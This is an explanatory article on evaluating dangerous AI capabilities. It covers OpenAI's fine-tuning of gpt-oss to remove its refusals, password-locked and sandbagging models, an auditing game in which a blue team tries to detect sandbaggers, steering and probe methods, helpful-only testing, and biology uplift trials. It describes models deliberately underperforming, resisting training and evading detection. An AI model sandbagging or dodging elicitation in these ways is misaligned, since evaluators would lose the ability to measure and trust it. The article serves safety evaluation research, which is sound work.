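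They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but money alone doesn't explain that limit. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum, though it leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

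Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites containing the solutions. Throughout, they used OpenAI's own training methods and the model's highest reasoning setting.

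The researchers wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They compared the model with human experts on four main tests.

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above it |
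| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, with a median expert at 42% | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4%, for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below it |

The released model had scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to respond. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Debugging laboratory procedures remained the weak point, even after training aimed at that skill.

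Their main reference was OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. To estimate what people could get out of o3 by evading its safeguards, they used a helpful-only version for the biology tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point on practical knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. (In the OpenAI model card, which reports results for the release version, o3 is ahead even on practical knowledge.) On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

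Other open models scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek R1-0528 on published procedures. Its clearest lead was on the unpublished procedures, where the difference was statistically significant. The other models had no comparable fine-tuning, so these results understate what attackers could have done with them and probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

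The researchers also tried voting, in which many copies of the model answer independently and the most common answer wins. On the test of practical knowledge, extra votes did not improve the score. Voting helps when the correct answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The result is therefore evidence against only one simple way of using more computation, on one multiple-choice test.

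Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and was three points below o3's. On five simulated network attacks, every model scored zero without hints, although the researchers expected a security professional to solve them all. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of runs, and it found helpful information by browsing in only 4%.

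Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including supervised training on successful runs by a precursor of o3 and having the model choose the best of several possible next actions. None added more than four points. They also estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need to solve 75% of the professional set, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

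### What the gpt-oss study bounds

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold in both areas, and OpenAI released the weights. The study is good evidence that an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget would have struggled to do much better with the reinforcement learning methods of 2025. OpenAI had more relevant experience than almost any such attacker, and its researchers were trying to raise the score.

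The evidence is weaker for other methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and covered some skills poorly. The hacking set, for example, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and many of the hacking failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon. A better scaffold could plausibly fix some of these, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. The model card describes the biology tests as probing "upper-bound capabilities" but states that the capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds".

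More biology data might also have helped, since OpenAI had filtered some out before training gpt-oss. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on about twice as much biological material, did no better on biology. This one comparison suggests that restoring the data would not readily improve performance.

Outside experts reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR thinks OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent, including more training on debugging procedures and a corrected version of a test that had overstated performance. The sixth was to give clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed its biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. This is a serious gap, because a limit on the model's score supports the verdict "below High" only if people know where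 High begins. The gap matters more because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the verdict depended heavily on how well the model debugged published procedures.

METR also notes that its remit excluded actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then build on. The study does not establish an upper limit on the capabilities that could result.

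The 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is out of date. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described open models in August 2026 as level with the leading closed ones. Even if they are still some months behind, an attacker would now probably start from something stronger than gpt-oss. Results for one model also may not carry over to larger ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared open models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters before and after their safeguards were removed, and found that the gap in dangerous capability widened with size.

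Attackers also have stronger models to copy from. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats training on a stronger model's outputs as a safety issue and stresses the need to protect reasoning traces in cybersecurity. The gpt-oss researchers had tried such training on a small scale with the precursor of o3 and gained nothing, but their result is weak evidence about training on the outputs of the much stronger models of 2026.

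### When training creates the ability

A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than a failure, because training can add an ability as well as reveal one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates the two cases using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours that the model can practically produce within a limited budget. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

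Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Let p₀(y|x) be the original chance of response y to prompt x, R(x,y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

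Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the original model was right once in 1,000 attempts, the trained one is right 96% of the time. The original model already had the skill in a rare and unreliable form, though it would look new on a benchmark. If the original chance was one in a trillion, training raises it only to about one in 45 million, and it can't raise a chance of zero at all.

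Li and Liu distinguish four situations.

| Before the training | What it takes to succeed reliably | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually produces the behaviour | Training makes it steadier | Elicitation |
| The behaviour appears only in a large number of samples | Training makes the rare successes common | Elicitation |
| Success requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, feedback on each step, or tools help the model get through the chain | Creation |
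| The model cannot produce the behaviour at all | New information, more pretraining or a different design | Creation |

The type of training does not establish whether fine-tuning created an ability or strengthened an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only make existing successes more frequent. Some researchers disagree, arguing that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. Li and Liu agree that it can, but credit the search, feedback or tools that let the model reach those strategies.

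The line between elicitation and creation depends on the budget. A behaviour that appears once in a million samples is accessible to someone who can draw a million samples and recognise the right one. Li and Liu accept this and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single agreed way to measure it. Elicitation and creation are therefore better seen as ends of a scale, and any claim about a model's "capability" needs to state how much training it includes.

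An attacker who has the weights can use an ability that fine-tuning created as well as one it elicited, so OpenAI was right to count anything its fine-tuning could add to gpt-oss. If a model runs only on its developer's servers and users cannot retrain it, they may never have access to an ability that fine-tuning added. The fine-tuned model's score can still serve as an upper bound, but one that is too high and might lead to unnecessary safeguards. The same is true when the concern is what a misaligned model could do by itself with the abilities it already has.

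After heavy training, a success shows what the trained model can do but no longer proves that the original model had the ability. The Bayesian calculation also changes, because it relied on the assumption that a model without the ability never passes.

Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model ever succeeds when given many more attempts. This works when the model succeeds rarely, but not when it is sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails every attempt looks the same as one that lacks the skill. For sandbagging, the amount of training needed is a better clue. If the model shows the skill after training on a hundred examples, while a similar model known to lack it needs thousands, the first model probably had the skill already.

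## Checking whether elicitation finds abilities known to be hidden

That comparison needs a model whose abilities researchers already know. They can also use such a model to test elicitation itself. They build one with a hidden ability, give it to people who do not have the key that unlocks it, and measure how much of the ability those people recover.

### Sandbagging and failed tests

A poor scaffold or a small token budget lowers a model's score by accident, usually on harmless tasks too. A sandbagging model, which underperforms deliberately, could do so only on the tasks that testers care about most. Further attempts would then fail for the same reason as the first, and any safety margin would be based on a score that the model had deliberately lowered.

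*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a model's abilities could end up hidden in tests. The model might underperform strategically to avoid the consequences of a high score. A dishonest developer might train it to fool evaluators. An honest developer might accidentally hide a dangerous skill while trying to remove it.

A score alone cannot show whether a model is sandbagging. As *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, underperformance is relative to what the model can do, which may be unknown. A model that scores 40% is sandbagging if it could get 80%, but 40% may be its best effort. Asking the model does not settle the question either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models from Meta. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.

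### The recovered share

Password-locked models avoid the problem of the unknown ability. The experimenters can supply the password and see what the model can do, then take the password away and let someone else try to get the same performance. Let L be the score of the locked model, T its true score with the password, and E the score after elicitation without the password. The recovered share is

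R = (E − L) / (T − L)

If a locked model scores 25% without the password, 75% with it, and 65% after elicitation, the recovered share is 40/50, or 80%. A share of zero means elicitation did not raise the score. The share can exceed 100% if training teaches the model something new as well as unlocking it, or if the password does not unlock everything the model can do.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good test model must meet two conditions. It must still have the hidden ability, because otherwise a failure to elicit it doesn't count against the method. The ability must also be hard to elicit. If a few turns of ordinary prompting are enough, a success shows that the ability was poorly hidden and provides little evidence about the method. The password ensures that the first condition is met, but the second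 is much harder to guarantee.

### What the first locked models showed

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. They fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks that required a long answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four.

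Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written answer gives the training algorithm more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, while a worked solution may run to hundreds of words.

Training on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds too, even those with a different password. But training on a kind of problem that was never locked did not work well. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their true scores, however many demonstrations they saw. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that a low score after such training is weaker evidence than it looks.

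When the researchers had no good examples but could grade answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of techniques. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in that study, but steering, which directly adjusts the model's internal activity, failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it to testers.

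### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. Real testers don't know whether a model is hiding something, so Taylor and colleagues at AISI, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest. A red team prepared five models. Three were honest, one sandbagged on many tasks, and one sandbagged only on hacking exercises. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest, but not with the other four.

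The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

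| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate after 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the thresholds, but it also made real mistakes. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. Its correct verdict on Oak relied more on a reasoning test, on which Oak was not sandbagging, than on the hacking exercises.

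The blue team misjudged Yew, a copy of the small honest reference model that had been padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to perform better, so when Yew did not, ordinary errors such as repeating a command that had already failed looked deliberate. The team had no way to know what Yew could really do, so it guessed from the model's apparent size.

Training was the most useful tool. The blue team chose one question that the model had struggled with, took a correct solution from a stronger model, and fine-tuned the model on that single example many times. On every task where the team tried this with Cedar, Cedar scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

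One correct demonstration therefore restored both sandbaggers' scores, but it raised Oak's about 2.7 times as much as the password, which adds only 13 points (a recovered share of about 270%). The demonstration must have done more than undo the sandbagging the password controls, perhaps by showing the model how to work through such exercises. Attributing the whole rise to sandbagging would greatly overestimate the sandbagging.

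Training on other tasks was less dependable. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on all tasks. Training Oak on anything other than hacking hardly changed its hacking score. During the game, the blue team had trained Oak on reasoning and programming questions, seen no change on the hacking exercises, and become less suspicious of it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either sandbagger and generally lowered their scores.

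### Why removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

The same training also improved some honest models. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points and the honest reference model's score on a reasoning test by the same amount. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves.

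This matters little to someone who only wants the model's best score, because they can train every model, use the higher result and ignore the reason for the rise. Detecting sandbagging requires separating deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure to bring out an ability, but both can produce the same rise. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement, which is sensible when looking for a best score but makes honest models look more suspicious.

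Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging, and training produces a large rise in the scores of all 5 and of 19 of the 95 honest models. If testers accused all 24 of sandbagging based on the rise alone, they would be wrong 79% of the time. They would still have obtained a better score for each of the 24 models.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the task being tested, without waiting to prove that a model is sandbagging. This seems right for judging capability. Detecting sandbagging still matters because a model that deliberately misleads its testers is a serious problem even if its abilities turn out to be modest.

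The probes came closest to detecting sandbagging without training. Their readings were clearly higher on Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act, partly because the readings also rose in response to harmless habits such as double negatives. The study had only one blue team and ten test models, five of them from an easier trial game, which is too few to estimate an error rate for any of these methods.

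### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap. Their new steering method, reference-grafting, recovered 94% to 101% without changing any weights.

The method works on activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text. Le and colleagues record them when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length one. At a few chosen layers of the model, they replace each activation h with

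h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

The second term removes the activation's current position along v, and the third replaces it with t, the average position in the honest runs. When the activation was moved gradually on one model, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way to the honest position, then rose sharply. Earlier attempts at steering may have failed because they pushed in the right direction but not far enough.

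In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from fine-tuning two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. Their own method adjusts a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text.

| Method, without the password | Accuracy, Mistral base | Accuracy, Mistral instruct |
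|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |

These figures are accuracies, not recovered shares, so they can't be compared directly with the 90% to 103%. But putting five examples in the prompt brought out far more than fine-tuning did, so the abilities were clearly there.

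The locks themselves are probably not the explanation. Niyigaba and colleagues used the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. Le and colleagues also tried reference-grafting on that paper's locked Mistral models and recovered 94% of the gap in one and 99% in the other.

The small number of training examples is a more likely cause. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told an unlocked model, Qwen3-32B, to underperform, and then fine-tuned it on four examples. Its accuracy on a science test averaged 77% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. With sixteen examples, the average was 92% and the standard deviation 1 point. The four-example results varied so much that a tester who did only one run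 could easily have concluded that the model was incapable.

The topic of the examples may also matter. Niyigaba and colleagues used examples from a test of general knowledge, while the locks on the Mistral models covered hazardous knowledge. Oak's results show that training on the wrong task can leave selective underperformance unchanged. Neither paper varied both the number and the source of the examples on the same locked models, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

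Le and colleagues achieved the 94% to 101% recovery with reference-grafting by using honest examples, which they made by supplying the password. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but a tester facing an unknown model would have no password to make even one. In a version that didn't use the password, the recovered share fell to about 28%. The higher figure therefore shows how well the method works for someone who can already get the model to behave honestly a few times. The fine-tuning result doesn't depend on the password, though it does require correct answers.

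Le and colleagues also tested a hardened version of the lock, on which fine-tuning recovered 19% at most. But Niyigaba and colleagues found that fine-tuning all the weights worked better on their hardened Mistral models than on the ordinary ones. No single figure therefore describes how much hidden ability fine-tuning recovers. Testers who report that a model failed even after fine-tuning should state how many examples they used, where the examples came from and how much the results varied between runs. They should also keep trying prompts after they have started training.

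### When nobody can supply good answers

Testers may have no correct demonstrations for the hardest tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines this case by training sandbagging models with only weaker models as supervisors. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, fine-tuning on a moderately weaker model's answers restored nearly full performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, the researchers had to add reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's errors.

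This is encouraging because the first stage only had to stop the model from underperforming, not teach it good answers, so that the second stage had real attempts to reward. But the method failed when the model could distinguish training from deployment, because it then performed well in training and resumed sandbagging afterwards.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples still recovered the suppressed abilities quickly.

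### From artificial locks to real models

These experiments are useful to testers only if real hidden abilities resemble the artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they do. A password lock may follow one simple rule, while a real model's underperformance could depend on its situation in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model.

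They checked one of these worries on a toy task with very small models of 18 million parameters. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to open as models that acquired it later. All of them eventually opened with little data, but nobody has repeated the comparison on a model of realistic size. The Decoder, in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, raises a similar doubt about the experiments with weak supervisors and adds that their tasks were short and had only one step. A long programming or research project would give a model many more opportunities to underperform slightly.

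The bias could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers did not have to work out when or how to underperform. A model that was really sandbagging might have to reason about this in writing, where testers could read it. They expect this could make real sandbagging easier to detect, but also that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might adapt to attempts to bring it out.

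Results from noise injection have depended heavily on the test model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to a model's weights could raise a sandbagger's score, and called this a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues saw scores roughly double on models that had only been told to underperform. On Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise averaged only 9% above the starting score on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 4% above it on tasks where they did not. On Le and colleagues' eleven locked models, noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap.

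A good record on locked models does not establish a detection probability for real ones. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the gap in all eleven of Le and colleagues' models. If these were a random sample of the hidden abilities that testers might face, eleven successes would support a detection probability of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. But the eleven models all had the same kind of lock and the same kind of task, so they are closer to one observation than to eleven.

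A failure on a locked model is easier to interpret than a success. If a team cannot recover an ability known to be there, its negative results on other models deserve little trust. If it succeeds, it has shown only that it can get past that particular lock. Developers could therefore require testing teams to first recover abilities from a locked model, ideally a locked copy of the model they want to assess. Redwood Research proposes a related method, in which a developer builds a model as a pessimistic stand-in for one that might be sandbagging.

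Even a perfect result would leave out abilities that nobody has observed. Researchers calculate the recovered share using the true score T, which they measure by giving the model the password. That score depends on the prompt, scaffold and budget they use. Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, and a team without the password also reaches 60%. The recovered share is 100%. If a better scaffold would have taken the unlocked model to 80%, the team has found only two-thirds of the hidden ability, and the experiment would not reveal the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore intend locked models as a check on abilities that the right prompt could reach, not on what new tools or further training might add.

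## Matching the skill and resources of the people who might misuse a model

Testers cannot anticipate every tool or training method that someone may invent, but for some risks they don't need to. A developer that is mainly worried about lone attackers with little money can argue that these attackers could not get help from its model to make a biological weapon, without claiming that nobody could.

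### Testers who stand in for attackers

Let S_t be the highest success rate that testers got from the model on a dangerous task, S_a the highest that the attackers would get, and p the rate that the developer considers dangerous. If

S_a ≤ S_t and S_t < p

then the attackers would stay below p. The testers need not have tried everything the attackers might try, as long as they did at least as well. But a test measures only S_t. That S_a is no higher is a claim about people, and it needs evidence of its own.

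In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Clymer calls testers a "bounding adversary" if they can do at least as well as the attackers. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled. The contractors could not do as much as everyone who works on AI in the open combined, but they can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so public advances do not put them at a disadvantage.

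The number of people is only one of the things to compare.

| What to compare | How testers may be ahead | How attackers may be ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People | A company can hire more testers than there are likely attackers | Nobody knows how many attackers there are |
| Skill | A team can combine biologists with experts on AI | States have specialists too |
| Time | Testers work full-time and share what they find | Attackers can go on for years after testing stops |
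| Computation | The developer has large data centres | States can afford a great deal, and prices fall for everyone |
| Access to the model | Testers can remove its safeguards and retrain it | Anyone with the weights can do the same |
| Secret methods | Testers may know how the developer trained the model | Attackers may keep a technique that works to themselves |

A smaller group can put in more work if it has more time. If the 100 contractors work for four weeks, they put in 400 person-weeks. Ten attackers who each spend a year on the problem put in 520. The contractors may still do better because they are more skilled and pool their discoveries, but the developer has to argue for that.

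AISI uses its elicitation experiments partly to model differences between attackers. Its protocol separates them by their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing power they have for methods such as teams of agents. Suppose a model scores 10% with plain prompts, 25% with prompts written by a biologist, and 40% when the biologist also has an engineer and a lot of computing power. Each score is an estimate for a different attacker. If the danger level is 30%, the model exceeds it only for the third.

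The rest of the protocol is a checklist for making such scores trustworthy. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix gross failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both positive and negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this protocol. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote it. It recommends exploring with two to five test items, tuning prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and using the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It also notes that elicitation need not aim at the upper bound, only at a level relevant to the question. That suits a claim about particular attackers, provided the testers say which ones.

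The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But testers need a clear advantage over misusers to establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. If one team of testers and nine equally skilled attackers search independently for ways to use a model, the testers have only a one-in-ten chance of finding the best one.

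### Testing the model without its safeguards

Testers can gain that advantage most easily through their access to the model. An attacker may get past a released model's refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying), through the company's own fine-tuning service, or by stealing the weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives these as reasons to test a version that does not refuse, called a helpful-only model. Testers with a helpful-only model don't need to find a jailbreak, so their result also covers an attacker who has found a perfect one.

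Testers who have only the released model can miss a serious ability. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to do a dangerous task, at random, and succeeds 60% of the time when it doesn't refuse. Testers will see it succeed in 3% of attempts, and they have a 54% chance of seeing no success in 20 attempts. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak would succeed 60% of the time.

The released model still needs testing, because its refusals matter to the decision. Bowen and colleagues set out the four possible combinations.

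| | Released model refuses reliably | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Low risk, even if the developer publishes the weights | Perhaps safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Perhaps safe as a hosted service, but not with open weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

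Testing only the released model shows which column it belongs in but not which row. As of early 2025, most outside testers, including METR and AISI, tested only released models, so no independent party could check what companies reported about the unprotected versions. Those reports were often vague. Anthropic described a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, although customers of its cloud service could fine-tune the model on any data.

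A helpful-only model may still underperform. Redwood Research argues that a general aversion to harm is fairly easy to train away, because it affects many tasks and including a few dangerous tasks in the training data will trigger it. Selective sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms only on certain tasks, could survive this training.

### Uplift trials

A red team of virologists with a helpful-only model can show what virologists are able to do with it, but not whether a student could do the same or how far the student would get with a search engine instead. Researchers address both questions with an uplift trial. They randomly divide participants into two groups, give both groups internet access and one group the model as well, and set everyone the same task. If p₁ is the share who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is the difference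 p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀.

A red team tries to be better than the attackers, whereas participants in a trial are supposed to resemble them. A trial therefore yields an estimate for people like its participants. It can support an upper bound only for attackers who are no more skilled, determined or well equipped than those participants.

The research group Active Site and its partners ran the largest published laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates, and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with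 their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, switched off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

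The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### What the null result leaves open

The difference was not significant, but this does not rule out an effect of the models. The interval is consistent with true completion rates of 3.5% without AI and 8.5% with it, which would be more than a doubling. It is also consistent with AI making people much less likely to finish.

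The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. When Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants, they assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of this size had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% finished without AI. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of an effect that large, and heard only that the result was not significant, should have lowered their estimate to about 40%.

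More detailed measures favoured AI. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a result on the outcome the researchers had registered in advance.

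The trial did rule out very large effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. Four of its 77 members did, which puts the upper end of a 95% interval for the group's completion rate at about 13%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result is good evidence that novices were not getting a fivefold uplift from the models of the time.

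The study is much weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where the DNA assembly task had gone wrong. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of DNA pieces and a method that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, which had made lack of manual skill look like the reason for most of the failures.

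Bad advice from the models had caused some of these failures, and the models handled badly written questions poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high a forecast for everyone, since people who passed the first stage may also have been better at the second. Still, the quality of the models' advice was part of the barrier that the trial measured, and it has since improved.

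The participants may also have been poor stand-ins for a determined attacker. They had four hours of training in using AI, could not study outside the sessions, and varied widely in how much they used the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. An attacker might learn to do better over a year. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to acquire materials, as an attacker would have to. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

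The effects are much larger on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Neither figure can substitute for the other, because answering questions and doing laboratory work require different skills.

### Smaller trials and stricter rules

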